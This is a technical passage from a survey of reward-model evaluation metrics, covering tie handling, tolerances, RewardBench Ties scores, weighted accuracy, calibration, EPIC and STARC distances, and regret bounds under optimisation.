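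| ρ | Original D | Original reversals | Two-level D | Two-level ties | Two-level reversals | Two-level Spec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 24.0% | 47.8% | 42.7% | 9.5% | 57.3% |
| 2 | 92.1% | 7.9% | 70.8% | 26.7% | 2.5% | 73.3% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 95.5% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 95.6% |

Perfection on both measures is now out of reach, and the threshold has a price. At ρ = 2 it removes about two thirds of the reversals, but it also turns many correct pairs into ties. Best-of-two would pick the better response in 84% of unequal pairs, down from 92%. (The gain on the Wimbledon list depended on a threshold chosen with hindsight for eight answers.)

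Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the gain in specificity always exceeds the loss in D under this model. Comparing the two directly assumes that a point of specificity is worth as much as a point of D, which is wrong for best-of-N selection. Specificity has no value there, because picking arbitrarily among equally good responses loses no utility. Any argument for specificity therefore has to rest on its effect on training.

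Whole-number utility is the hardest assumption to replace, because responses can't always be sorted into classes by whether a person can tell them apart. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, proposed a weaker structure, the semiorder, which corresponds to a utility scale with a just noticeable difference. Under a semiorder, a person can be indifferent between a and b and between b and c but still prefer a to c.

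Suppose an evaluator counts responses as equally good when people can't tell them apart, and people can't tell a from b or b from c but can tell that a is better than c. Perfect specificity then requires r(a) = r(b) and r(b) = r(c), so r(a) = r(c), while perfect discrimination requires r(a) > r(c). No reward function, discrete or continuous, can satisfy both, so the perfect discretisation exists only where utility falls into classes.

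### How the mix of pairs moves accuracy

Most benchmarks leave out equal pairs. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) gives each prompt one chosen and one rejected response and counts a win if the chosen one scores higher. Specificity therefore has zero weight, and the benchmark measures only D. ArmoRM led the original leaderboard with a score of 89.0, and Viswanathan and colleagues put the current best at 94%. A model with either score could have any specificity from 0 to 100%.

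RewardBench 2's four-response format also compares the right response only with wrong ones. The exception is the Ties subset (102 of 1,865 prompts), where Malik and colleagues include several right answers and check whether the score gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. A reward model can pass this check without giving any two right answers the same score.

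When a test set contains equal pairs, their share affects accuracy even if the reward model stays the same. If q is the share, accuracy is D + q · (Spec − D). Adding equal pairs therefore lowers the accuracy of any reward model whose D exceeds its specificity and raises the accuracy of any whose D is below it. It can also change how reward models rank by accuracy. For example, ArmoRM is more accurate than its two-level version when fewer than one pair in seven is equal, and less accurate when more are.

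Deutsch and colleagues report that the share of Chinese–English pairs that tied rose from 23% in the 2021 translation data to 41% in the 2022 data. The accuracy of a metric with D = 75% and no specificity would drop from 58% to 44% between the two years solely because more pairs tied. On the 2022 English–German data, a metric that gave every translation the same score reached 53.4% accuracy, about seven points below the best real metric. Grunau and Linn describe the same effect in medicine. An exercise stress test for coronary disease, with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 91%, is about 89% accurate when 5% of patients have the disease and 63% accurate when 90% do.

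Reporting D and Spec separately removes the influence of q, but D still depends on how hard the unequal pairs are. *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods* makes the same point about sensitivity and specificity. A test's accuracy can be close to 100% in a sample of very sick and very healthy people.

Strict specificity has the opposite weakness, because it is close to zero for any reward model with finely graded scores, whichever pairs the evaluator draws. The evaluator needs a tolerance above zero to distinguish Skywork V1's gap of 18 points between Djokovic and Farah from ArmoRM's gap of 0.001 between Farah and Cabal.

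## Choosing how close two rewards must be to count as tied

Rewards rarely tie exactly, because each is a number with many digits. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore use a tolerance ε, the largest reward gap that still counts as a tie:

D(ε) = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε | u(a) > u(b))

Spec(ε) = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε | u(a) = u(b))

At ε = 0, these are the strict measures. As ε increases, D can only fall, because some correctly ranked pairs become ties, and specificity can only rise. Once ε reaches the difference between the highest and lowest rewards, every pair ties and the reward model scores the same as a constant one.

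For ArmoRM on the Wimbledon prompt, Viswanathan and colleagues set ε to 0.008. Djokovic, Halep and Strýcová still score higher than both wrong answers (Hingis and Sock), and Hsieh still scores higher than Hingis. Hsieh leads Sock by only 0.007, so that pair now ties. D is 7/12, or 58.3%, down from 75%. Three of the 16 equal pairs fall within the tolerance (Strýcová and Hsieh, Farah and Cabal, and the two wrong answers), so specificity is 3/16, or 18.75%.

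The drop in D makes the tolerance look more harmful than it is. The tolerance turned two correct pairs into ties, but it also turned both reversals into ties, so accuracy with half credit for ties stays at 79%.

The tolerance is in the reward model's own units. Viswanathan and colleagues use a tolerance of 3 for Skywork V1 on the same prompt, which is 375 times as large, because that model's rewards spread over more than 20 points.

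### A perfect ranker with a tolerance

In theory, the natural unit for ε is the reward gap between neighbouring utility classes. The reward model in the zero-specificity proof ranks every unequal pair correctly. If its noise is uniform over a range exactly as wide as that gap, and the gap is 1, then the difference t between two responses' noise has a triangular distribution on [−1, 1] with density 1 − |t|.

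If a is one class above b, the reward gap is 1 + t. It fails to exceed the tolerance when t ≤ ε − 1. That tail of the distribution is a small triangle with base ε and height ε, so

D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2.

If a and b are in the same class, the reward gap is just t. It exceeds the tolerance in two tails, each a triangle with base and height 1 − ε, so

Spec(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε)² = ε(2 − ε).

Both formulas hold for ε between 0 and 1. Responses two or more classes apart always differ by more than 1, so D stays at 100% for them.

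The average of the two, or combined score, is

T(ε) = 1/2 + ε − 3ε²/4.

Its slope is 1 − 3ε/2, which reaches zero at ε = 2/3, where T = 5/6.

| ε (in class gaps) | D | Spec | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 19% | 59% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 44% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 75% | 81% |
| 2/3 | 78% | 89% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 75% |

Raising the tolerance from zero to a quarter of the class gap lowers D by only 3 points and raises specificity by 44 points, because small gaps are common within a class and rare between classes. But no tolerance brings the combined score above 83%, whereas the two-level version of the same reward scores 100% at every tolerance below 1.

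With normally distributed noise, the best tolerance depends on how good the reward model is. If ρ is again the class gap in standard deviations of noise, the formulas of Viswanathan and colleagues become

D(ε) = Φ(ρ(1 − ε)/√2) and Spec(ε) = 2Φ(ρε/√2) − 1,

and the combined score peaks at ε = 1/2 + 2 ln 2/ρ². For ρ = 4 the peak is at 0.59 class gaps, where D is 88%. For ρ = 2 it is at 0.85, and D there is 59%, compared with 92% at zero tolerance. For ρ = 1 it is at 1.89, nearly twice the distance between the classes. A noisy reward model thus gets its best combined score by treating most pairs as ties.

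### What equal weighting implies

The combined score at zero tolerance doesn't distinguish a perfect ranker from a constant reward because it largely measures how well a difference in reward signals a difference in utility. A perfect ranker without ties gives the two responses in every pair different rewards, and a constant reward gives them the same reward, so neither shows whether the responses differ in quality. The ranker does show which response is better when they differ.

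Equal weighting also amounts to assuming that half the pairs in the test set tie in utility. Three-valued accuracy weights specificity by q, the share of pairs that tie, so it equals the combined score when q = 1/2. In the uniform-noise model, accuracy is highest at a tolerance of ε = 2q/(1 + q), which is zero if no pairs tie, 0.18 class gaps if a tenth do, and 2/3 of a class gap if half do.

ArmoRM's results on the Wimbledon prompt show where maximising the combined score can lead.

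| ε | D | Spec | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 0% | 38% |
| 0.008 | 58% | 19% | 39% |
| 0.010 | 58% | 31% | 45% |
| 0.017 | 33% | 50% | 42% |
| 0.042 | 25% | 81% | 53% |
| 0.053 | 0% | 100% | 50% |

The best tolerance is 0.042, more than twice the gap of 0.019 between the average rewards for right and wrong answers. At this tolerance, ArmoRM loses two thirds of its correct rankings and scores three points above a constant reward. At 0.008, it scores 11 points below a constant reward, although it is plainly more useful. Evaluators should therefore always report D alongside the combined score, and it would be sensible to rule out any tolerance that pushes D below some minimum.

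### Why ties under a tolerance are not transitive

If a and b are equally good, and so are b and c, then a and c must be equally good. Ties under a tolerance don't follow this rule. For example, ArmoRM gives Strýcová 0.048, Hsieh 0.042 and Sock 0.035. At ε = 0.008, Strýcová ties with Hsieh and Hsieh ties with Sock, but Strýcová beats Sock by 0.013. Deutsch and colleagues note the same limitation with scores of 1, 2 and 3 and a tolerance of 1.

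Such a chain contains at least one error whatever the true utility classes are, because if both ties are correct, all three answers are equally good and Strýcová's win over Sock is wrong. Here the win is correct, and the tie between Hsieh and Sock is the error. D and specificity can both be 100% only if the rewards within each class span no more than ε and the gaps between neighbouring classes are all larger than ε.

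Treating rewards within a fixed tolerance of each other as tied produces a semiorder, which Luce proposed as a model of human preferences. The standard example is 401 cups of coffee whose sugar increases from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube, a difference too small for anyone to taste.

For responses like these cups, non-transitive ties are correct, and sorting the responses into classes would be a mistake. The definitions above use a semiorder for rewards and classes for utility. An evaluator with graded utility labels could instead apply a tolerance to both, and count two responses as equally good if their utilities differ by at most some δ. A reward model that matched utility exactly would then score 100% on both measures with ε = δ.

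A fixed tolerance also assumes that a given gap means the same thing everywhere on the scale. Luce's theory allows the just noticeable difference to change with the level of utility. Deutsch and colleagues tried relative gaps instead of absolute ones and found that it made little difference, though they tested only translation metrics.

Non-transitive ties are a bigger problem in training, because the algorithm needs one number per response. If Strýcová gets the same number as Hsieh, and Hsieh the same number as Sock, then Strýcová can't score higher than Sock. A developer who wants near-ties to have no effect on training has to sort the responses into groups, as the reward clustering method of Viswanathan and colleagues does, and decide which group Hsieh belongs in.

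### The Ties subset of RewardBench 2

The 102-prompt Ties subset of RewardBench 2 is the main public test of how reward models score equally good answers. Malik and colleagues wrote the prompts by hand, with some help from AI models, and checked the answers manually. A typical prompt is "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. Each prompt comes with at least one right answer and at least three wrong ones.

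The benchmark scores these prompts with two pass-or-fail checks rather than a fixed tolerance. Accuracy requires every right answer to beat every wrong one, and margin requires the gap between right and wrong answers to exceed the spread among the right ones. Viswanathan and colleagues give the Ties score as 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × margin, averaged over prompts.

A prompt can pass both checks and still have a specificity of zero at a tolerance well above zero. Suppose a reward model gives three wrong answers rewards of 0, 0.11 and 0.22, and four right answers rewards of 0.62, 0.74, 0.87 and 1. The lowest right answer is 0.40 above the highest wrong one, and the right answers span 0.38, so the prompt gets full marks. No two rewards are within 0.10 of each other, so specificity is zero at that tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.38, D and specificity are both 100%.

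If a prompt passes the margin check, there is some tolerance at which all its right answers tie and still beat every wrong answer. The span of the right answers' rewards is one such tolerance. Spec(ε) is stricter because it applies one tolerance to every prompt, while the tolerance that works for the margin check can differ from prompt to prompt. The margin check also doesn't depend on how far apart the wrong answers are.

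Viswanathan and colleagues object that a policy can learn from any difference in reward between two right answers, including one that passes the margin check. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to their own measure at any tolerance above zero.

### Specificity of four public reward models

Viswanathan and colleagues measured D and specificity for four reward models on the Ties prompts. They first rescaled each prompt's rewards so that the tolerance of 0.10 meant a tenth of the spread in that prompt's rewards. Rescaling removes the prompt constant c(x) and makes reward models with different units comparable.

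| Reward model | D(0.10) | Spec(0.10) | Combined score | Accuracy check | Margin check | Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 42.4% | 70.8% | 99.0% | 52.0% | 80.2 |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 45.2% | 71.7% | 88.2% | 46.1% | 71.4 |
| GRM | 97.0% | 41.4% | 69.2% | 83.3% | 44.1% | 67.7 |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 35.4% | 64.4% | 68.6% | 20.6% | 49.4 |

All four models almost always rank a right answer clearly above a wrong one, but they give most pairs of equally good answers clearly different rewards. The accuracy check separates the models much more sharply than D does, because a model fails a prompt if it misranks even one pair. Skywork V1 leads V2 by nine points on the Ties score but trails it on specificity by a margin too small to mean much, given the reported standard deviations of about 1.5 points.

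For comparison with the specificity column, if rewards were spread evenly over the rescaled range regardless of quality, about 19% of pairs would fall within 0.10 of each other. The perfect ranker with uniform noise would have a specificity of about 36% and a D of 98%, because with two classes its rewards span two class gaps, so a threshold of 0.10 equals 0.2 gaps. The four models are roughly similar to this second case. However, a ranker whose noise filled the whole gap between classes would rarely pass the margin check, and Skywork V1 passes it on half the prompts.

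Viswanathan and colleagues chose a tolerance of 0.10 because it gave the unprocessed rewards their strongest results in most settings. This is fair to the unprocessed rewards when comparing them with processed ones, as the paper did. But 0.10 isn't an estimate of how large a gap matters to a reader or to a training algorithm, and a larger tolerance would have produced higher specificity and lower D for all four models. The finding that reward models have a specificity of about 40% therefore depends on the tolerance.

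Rescaling also makes the result depend on which responses are in the set. Measured from the lowest reward to the highest, the spread of ArmoRM's Wimbledon scores is 0.053, so a tenth of it is 0.0053. At that tolerance, D is 67% and specificity is 12.5%. If the evaluator adds one nonsensical answer that scores −0.1, the spread grows to 0.184. On the original 28 pairs, D then falls to 33% and specificity rises to 50%, although none of their rewards has changed. When all the responses are good, rescaling instead stretches tiny differences over the full range, which makes the reward model look oversensitive.

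In their utility labels, Viswanathan and colleagues also treat all the wrong answers to a prompt as equally bad. For the rainbow prompt, "pink" and "Tuesday" are both wrong, but a reader could reasonably find "pink" the better attempt, and a reward model that scores it higher loses specificity. The assumption matters most for prompts with a single right answer, because every equal pair then consists of two wrong answers. Reporting specificity separately for pairs of right answers and pairs of wrong answers would show how much of the measured oversensitivity comes from the pairs of wrong answers.

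Malik and colleagues list ArmoRM at 66.3 on the Ties subset, 17 points above the figure in the table, so the two groups must have scored it somewhat differently. Training data can also change the score a lot. The best reward models that Malik and colleagues built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 62.4 with one preference dataset, 56.0 with another, and 87.6 with both. With Tulu 8B SFT as the base model, the scores were 56.1 and 57.5 with the same datasets separately, and only 60.6 with both.

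### Other ways to set the tolerance

Deutsch and colleagues choose the tolerance ε automatically, with a procedure called tie calibration. It tries the score gap of every pair in the test set as a candidate and keeps the one that gives the highest three-valued accuracy. Each metric gets its own tolerance, so differences in scale don't matter. On the 2022 English–German data, the selected values ranged from 0 for MaTESe, whose scores already tie often, to 15 for a metric based on GPT-3.5, with 0.04 for Metric-X.

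Tie calibration is meant to let us compare metrics that tie often with metrics that almost never do. In one comparison of 18 metrics, MaTESe ranked 16th and the GPT-4 metric 15th under the version of Kendall's tau that counts ties as errors. With tie calibration, MaTESe ranked fourth and the GPT-4 metric sixth, while Metric-X stayed first. The Workshop on Machine Translation has since adopted the method, and *MetaMetrics-MT* (2024) reports the workshop's 2024 results with it.

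One of the candidate tolerances makes every pair tie, so a metric's calibrated accuracy can't fall below that of a constant. REUSE, a metric whose scores correlated negatively with the human ones, got exactly the same calibrated accuracy as a constant. ArmoRM also does no better than a constant on the Wimbledon prompt. Its best three-valued accuracy at any tolerance is 16/28 = 57%, so its calibrated accuracy wouldn't show that it ranks most unequal pairs correctly.

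The calibrated tolerance also depends on how many pairs tie. Deutsch and colleagues selected ε for the metric BLEURT-20 on one year's data and applied it to another's. For English–German, the two years' best tolerances differed by 0.03, and accuracy changed by a relative 2%. For Chinese–English, the best ε for the 2021 data was close to zero and worked poorly on the 2022 data, which had far more ties. The uniform-noise formula predicts a shift in this direction, since the best tolerance rises with q.

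Deutsch and colleagues argue that calibrating the tolerance on the test set is still fair for ranking metrics, because every metric gets the same advantage. That argument is reasonable for a leaderboard, but such calibration is a weaker basis for stating how specific a single reward model is, because the evaluator has used the test set's answers to pick the tolerance.

A separate labelled set avoids this problem. The evaluator sorts responses to some prompts into classes of equal quality, picks ε on those prompts, and fixes it before scoring the test set. Viswanathan and colleagues wrote 13 such prompts to tune the settings of reward clustering, including the gap below which two rewards count as equivalent. They chose a gap of 10 for both Skywork models, 5 for GRM and 0.08 for ArmoRM. Clustering also allows for uncertainty in each reward, so these values aren't quite tolerances in the sense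 used here. Even so, 0.08 is strikingly large for ArmoRM, since it is ten times the tolerance in their Wimbledon example and exceeds the model's whole range on that prompt. Thirteen prompts is a small sample, and the Chinese–English result suggests that the labelled prompts need about the same share of ties as the test prompts.

The evaluator can also report D and specificity over the whole range of tolerances instead of choosing one. Deutsch and colleagues plot such curves for COMET-22 and find that, at almost every tolerance, it identifies ties more reliably than it ranks unequal pairs. They suggest choosing the point on the curve that suits the metric's use. For a reward model used in best-of-N, that would mean a tolerance near zero, because specificity has no value there.

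Plotting D against oversensitivity as ε varies gives a curve much like an ROC curve, and multiplying all rewards by the same factor doesn't change it. The area under the curve is the probability that a random unequal pair has a larger reward gap, in the right direction, than a random equal pair has in either direction. This area is 92% for the perfect ranker with uniform noise and 25% for random rewards. It is zero for a constant reward if ties count as failures, so it distinguishes a constant reward from the perfect ranker, while the combined score at ε = 0 can't. ArmoRM gets about 39% on the Wimbledon prompt.

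None of these methods accounts for how much better one response is than another. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) criticizes tie-calibrated accuracy for this, because it still depends only on how a metric ranks each pair. Once a reward gap exceeds the tolerance, ranking two nearly equal responses in the wrong order lowers accuracy as much as ranking a harmful response above an excellent one.

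## Weighing errors by the size of the utility difference

Suppose a test set has ten pairs of responses. In five of them the better response has 1 more unit of utility than the other, and in the other five it has 0.1 more. Two reward models each rank nine pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 90%. But the first model misranks a pair with a gap of 0.1 and the second misranks a pair with a gap of 1, so the second model's error loses ten times as much utility.

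Weighted accuracy counts each pair in proportion to its utility difference Δu:

weighted accuracy = (sum of |Δu| over correctly ordered pairs) / (sum of |Δu| over all pairs).

The ten gaps add up to 5.5. The first model's weighted accuracy is 5.4/5.5 = 98.2%, and the second's is 4.5/5.5 = 81.8%. A pair whose rewards tie can contribute half its weight. Pairs with equal utility have no weight, so specificity doesn't affect the result.

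Weighted accuracy determines how much a reward model improves best-of-two selection over a random choice from the pair. A correct ranking gains half of |Δu| relative to a random choice, and a reversal loses half of it. Over all pairs, the reward model therefore achieves a fraction 2 × (weighted accuracy) − 1 of the gain from perfect selection, which is 96% for the first model and 64% for the second. The policy regret, meaning the utility lost by optimising the reward model instead of utility itself, averages 0.01 per pair for the first model and 0.1 for the second.

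Weighting makes the estimate noisier because a few pairs can dominate it. The ten pairs above carry about as much information as six equally weighted pairs, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σ|Δu|)² / Σ|Δu|².

### What the weights require

Adding a constant to all the utilities for a prompt doesn't change Δu, but the utilities for all prompts have to be in the same unit. If the five small gaps came from a second prompt, and its labeller had used a scale ten times as wide, all ten gaps would be 1 and both models would again score 90%.

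An evaluator who doubts that utilities are on the same scale across prompts can compute weighted accuracy within each prompt and average the results. This method needs a consistent scale only within each prompt, but it weights every prompt equally, so a question about drug doses counts no more than a request for a limerick.

Labels that are only right or wrong can't provide useful weights, because every unequal pair has the same gap and weighted accuracy equals discriminative ability. Gaps inferred from votes with the Bradley-Terry model are a poor substitute, because they reflect how consistent the votes are rather than the size of the utility difference. Ratings or labels of preference strength are better if labellers use them consistently.

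Weighted accuracy also uses only the order of the rewards. In the earlier example with utilities 0, 2 and 10 and rewards 0, 8 and 10, weighted accuracy is 100%, even though policy-gradient training on those rewards moves the probability of the middle response in the wrong direction.

### Accuracy under Gaussian noise

How much utility a given accuracy is worth depends on where the errors fall. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, work this out for a simple model in which reward is utility plus independent noise:

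r = u + z, with u ~ N(0, σ_u²) and z ~ N(0, σ_z²).

The correlation between reward and utility is ρ = σ_u / √(σ_u² + σ_z²). For two independent responses, the utility difference Δu and the noise difference Δz are independent and normal, with variances 2σ_u² and 2σ_z². Dividing each by its standard deviation gives two standard normal variables, X and Y. The better response gets the higher reward when X and σ_u·X + σ_z·Y have the same sign.

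The point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The line X = 0 and the line σ_u·X + σ_z·Y = 0 cross at an angle θ with cos θ = ρ, and the two signs differ only inside two opposite wedges of that angle. The probability of a reversal is therefore 2θ/2π = θ/π, which gives

accuracy = 1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Wen and colleagues reach the same probability through an integral, which they considered too complex to solve analytically and evaluated numerically:

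accuracy = 1 − ∫₀^∞ [1/(σ_u√π)] · exp(−x²/(4σ_u²)) · Φ(−x/(√2·σ_z)) dx.

It does have a closed form. Substituting x = √2·σ_u·t and writing k = σ_u/σ_z turns the integral into

I(k) = 2 ∫₀^∞ φ(t) · Φ(−kt) dt,

where φ is the standard normal density. At k = 0 this is 1/2. Its derivative with respect to k is −1/(π(1 + k²)), so I(k) = 1/2 − arctan(k)/π and the accuracy is 1/2 + arctan(σ_u/σ_z)/π. An angle whose tangent is σ_u/σ_z has sine ρ, so the two formulas agree.

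In this model, responses with reward r have an average utility of ρ²·r. If ρ² is 0.5 and optimisation raises the average reward by 2 points, average utility rises by 1 point and the other point is noise. Wen and colleagues describe this as the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because selecting on a noisy score also selects for noise that happens to raise the score.

| Accuracy | Correlation ρ | Real share of reward gain, ρ² | Weighted accuracy, (1 + ρ)/2 |
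|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.10 | 65.5% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 85.4% |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.65 | 90.5% |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 97.6% |
| 95% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99.4% |

Best-of-N picks a response whose reward is, on average, m standard deviations above the mean, where m depends only on N. The response's utility is on average ρ·m·σ_u above the mean, compared with m·σ_u for selection on utility itself. Best-of-N therefore gets a fraction ρ of the possible utility gain, whatever N is. At 75% accuracy, this fraction is 71%, even though half the reward gain is noise.

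Weighted accuracy is higher than plain accuracy in every row because noise mostly reverses close pairs. At 75% accuracy, the reward model ranks a pair correctly 53% of the time if the utilities differ by a tenth of a standard deviation, and 98% of the time if they differ by three standard deviations. Under this Gaussian model, accuracy and weighted accuracy determine each other, so weighted accuracy is useful for detecting departures from the model. If a reward model has 90% accuracy but a weighted accuracy far below the expected 97.6%, and the utilities look roughly normal, its mistakes are larger than independent Gaussian noise would produce.

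These departures matter because more selection always helps in the Gaussian model, but in some of Wen and colleagues' experiments, true reward fell as selection became stronger.

### Squared error

A more direct way to take size into account is to average the squared difference between reward and utility, (r − u)². But this average also changes with things that don't affect the policy. For example, adding 5 to every reward raises the squared error of a perfect reward model from 0 to 25. Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the squared error can also be tiny for a reward model that ranks everything backwards. This happens when utility is multiplied by a tiny positive number and the reward is the negative of the result.

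An evaluator can remove most of the problem by subtracting each prompt's average reward from its rewards and its average utility from its utilities, then multiplying the rewards by the factor that best fits them to the utilities. In the Gaussian model, the remaining squared error is 1 − ρ² times the variance of utility, which is half the variance at 75% accuracy.

Even a sensibly scaled squared error translates loosely into regret. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, study a policy that always picks the highest-reward response from a finite list. They normalise rewards to sum to zero for each prompt and bound regret by

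regret ≤ c · (squared error)^(1/(3 − 2α)),

where c is a constant and α, between 0 and 1, describes how clear people's preferences are. Formally, the share of prompts on which the best response beats a given rival with a probability of at most 1/2 + t must be no more than a constant times t^(α/(1−α)). A high α means that close contests for first place are rare.

Cutting this bound by a factor of 10 requires reducing the squared error by a factor of 1,000 if α = 0, 100 if α = 0.5, and about 10 as α approaches 1. This is because a reward model can rank another response above the best one only if its errors on the two add up to at least the utility gap between them. A given squared error therefore does less harm when the best response has much higher utility than the others.

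### Calibration of reward gaps

Calibration compares reward gaps with people's choices. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 2.2 predicts that judges prefer the higher-scoring response 90% of the time, and an evaluator can check whether they do. Expected calibration error sorts pairs into bins by reward gap and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (share of pairs in bin) × |observed accuracy in bin − predicted accuracy in bin|.

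Calibration error, unlike the order-based measures, depends on the scale of the rewards. If every reward gap is 2.2 and the reward model is right in 90% of pairs, its calibration error is zero. Tripling the rewards raises the predicted agreement to 99.9% and the error to about 0.10. Best-of-N still selects the same responses, but in training with a KL penalty, tripling the rewards has the same effect as dividing β by three.

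Calibration is a poor measure of how useful a reward model is. A constant reward gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. If the order within each pair is random, its calibration error is zero, but it gives a policy nothing to learn from. Calibration alone therefore cannot bound regret. Wen and colleagues also found that expected calibration error was almost unrelated to policy regret.

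For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports calibration error but bases its comparisons on scores that also reward informative predictions. One is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower scores are better. In the example above, the calibrated model scores 0.09, the tripled one 0.10 and the constant 0.25, so the score separates the constant from the useful models but penalises the tripling only slightly.

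Their own reward is the probability that a single answer to a mathematics problem is correct, so its values can be compared across prompts. They fitted its two calibration parameters on 1,024 labelled responses from other models and then froze them. On answers that a policy wrote during training, the calibration error was 0.074, against 0.141 when the next-token probabilities of the same underlying language model were used instead. The company that built the reward model made this comparison. The reward's calibration can also fail on new material. On problems that the starting policy mostly got wrong, the reward averaged 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

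### EPIC and STARC

EPIC and STARC measure the distance between two reward functions, excluding differences that don't affect which policy is best. Both come from general reinforcement learning, where an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward at each step. One excluded difference is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to s′, where Φ is any function of the state and γ discounts later rewards. The added terms cancel along the agent's path, except for one that depends only on the starting state.

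Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced EPIC. It removes potential shaping from both functions, computes the correlation ρ between the results over some chosen distribution of steps, and converts it to a distance:

EPIC = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent functions and 1 for exact opposites. If the task ends after a language model writes one response, one can set γ = 0, and removing the shaping then means subtracting each prompt's average reward. The distance therefore doesn't change if one adds a prompt constant c(x) or multiplies all rewards by the same positive factor. It can change if the factor varies between prompts, so EPIC requires a common unit of utility, as weighted accuracy does. In the Gaussian model, an accuracy of 75% corresponds to an EPIC distance of 0.38, and 90% to 0.16.

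Because EPIC obeys the triangle inequality, an evaluator can compare many reward models with a stand-in for utility that takes many resources to build. If the stand-in lies within 0.05 of true utility, each model's distance from utility is at most 0.05 more than its distance from the stand-in.

Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the policy that is optimal for the reward model is at most

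16 · K · ‖u‖₂ · EPIC / (1 − γ).

Here ‖u‖₂ measures the size of the utility function, and K is an upper limit on how many times more often the optimal policies take any step than the distribution used to compute EPIC does. If the distribution gives a response a probability of one in a million and an optimal policy always writes it, K is at least a million. The bound is then useful only if the EPIC distance is below about one ten-millionth.

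There is no matching lower bound on regret, so a large EPIC distance doesn't prove that regret is high. Gleave and colleagues note that no distance could give such a bound for every environment, since all policies do equally well where actions have no effect.

Skalse and colleagues' STARC distances avoid this problem by taking the environment into account. They remove shaping, as well as changes to the reward for particular outcomes that leave the expected reward of each action the same. They then divide each reward function by its size and measure the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when the two functions rank all policies in the same order.

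For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, this reduces to centring and rescaling. The utilities 0, 2 and 10 become −4, −2 and 6 after centring, and the rewards 0, 8 and 10 become −6, 2 and 4. Both centred lists have Euclidean length √56, and their correlation is 44/56 ≈ 0.79. The EPIC distance is 0.33, and STARC with ordinary Euclidean distance gives 0.65. Both distances therefore measure an error that accuracy and weighted accuracy do not.

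The error can matter even though both functions agree on the best response. A policy that always gives the middle response has an average reward of 8, the same as one that gives the top response 80% of the time and the bottom response otherwise. But the first policy has an average utility of 2, and the second has 8. A developer who stops training early could end up with the first policy and be unable to tell it from the second by average reward.

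STARC's regret bounds cover such cases. If the reward model scores policy π₂ at least as high as π₁, then the utility lost by moving from π₁ to π₂, as a share of the range between the best and worst achievable utility, is at most a constant times the STARC distance. For any reward model and utility function, there is also some such move that loses at least a smaller constant times the distance. Skalse and colleagues show that EPIC guarantees neither bound, since its own upper bound is relative to ‖u‖₂, which can be very large even when the achievable range is very small.

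In tests on small random environments with 32 states and four actions, covering 49,152 pairs of reward functions, EPIC's correlation with regret was 0.78. A comparable STARC distance reached 0.86, and using a different norm raised this to 0.87.

These guarantees are hard to carry over to language models. The theorems assume finite sets of states and actions and an exact distance, and computing that distance would require every possible response. An evaluator can only sample responses, and sampling noise inflates the estimated distance. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two equivalent reward functions, when the true distance is zero. Their estimate for exactly opposite reward functions was 1.71, so the estimates ranked the two pairs correctly despite being inaccurate.

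### Low error on the training distribution

Every measure so far averages over some distribution of responses, and optimisation changes that distribution. Low training error therefore does not guarantee low regret, as the subtitle of *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) states. A small example shows how and when a reward model with low training error can still produce high regret.

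Suppose that all responses to a prompt have utilities between 0 and 1, and that a reward model scores them all correctly except for one response with utility 0, to which it gives a reward of 10. If this response has a probability of one in a million on the training distribution, the mean squared error is 100/1,000,000 = 0.0001. The response appears in about two pairs per million, so pairwise accuracy is almost perfect. But a policy that fully maximises reward always writes this response.

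The harm from the error depends on how strongly the developer optimises. Best-of-100 sampling is nearly safe, because the flawed response appears in only about one in 10,000 sets of 100 samples. With a million samples, it appears 63% of the time. In training with a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives the flawed response a probability of at most about 2% when β = 1, but at least 98% when β = 0.5.

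Low error guarantees low regret if optimisation can't move the policy far from the training distribution. If no response becomes more than K times as likely as it was in training, the mean squared error under the new policy is at most K times the training error. Low error also guarantees low regret if every response has probability at least p in training, for some fixed p. With a root-mean-square error of ε, no single reward can be off by more than ε/√p, so regret is at most 2ε/√p. This bound shrinks to zero with the error, but an enormous number of text responses are very unlikely, so p is tiny and the bound is large unless the error is tiny too. In the example, ε = 0.01 and p is at most one in a million, so the bound is at least 20 on a utility scale that runs from 0 to 1.

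Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that better algorithms can't remove this dependence. They compare the chosen response with those of a good target policy π*, and measure how well the starting model π_ref already covers that target:

C = average of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over responses y from π*.

If the target policy writes only the best 1% of the starting model's responses, in their original proportions, C is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any method of choosing responses with the help of a reward model, there are cases in which the regret is at least

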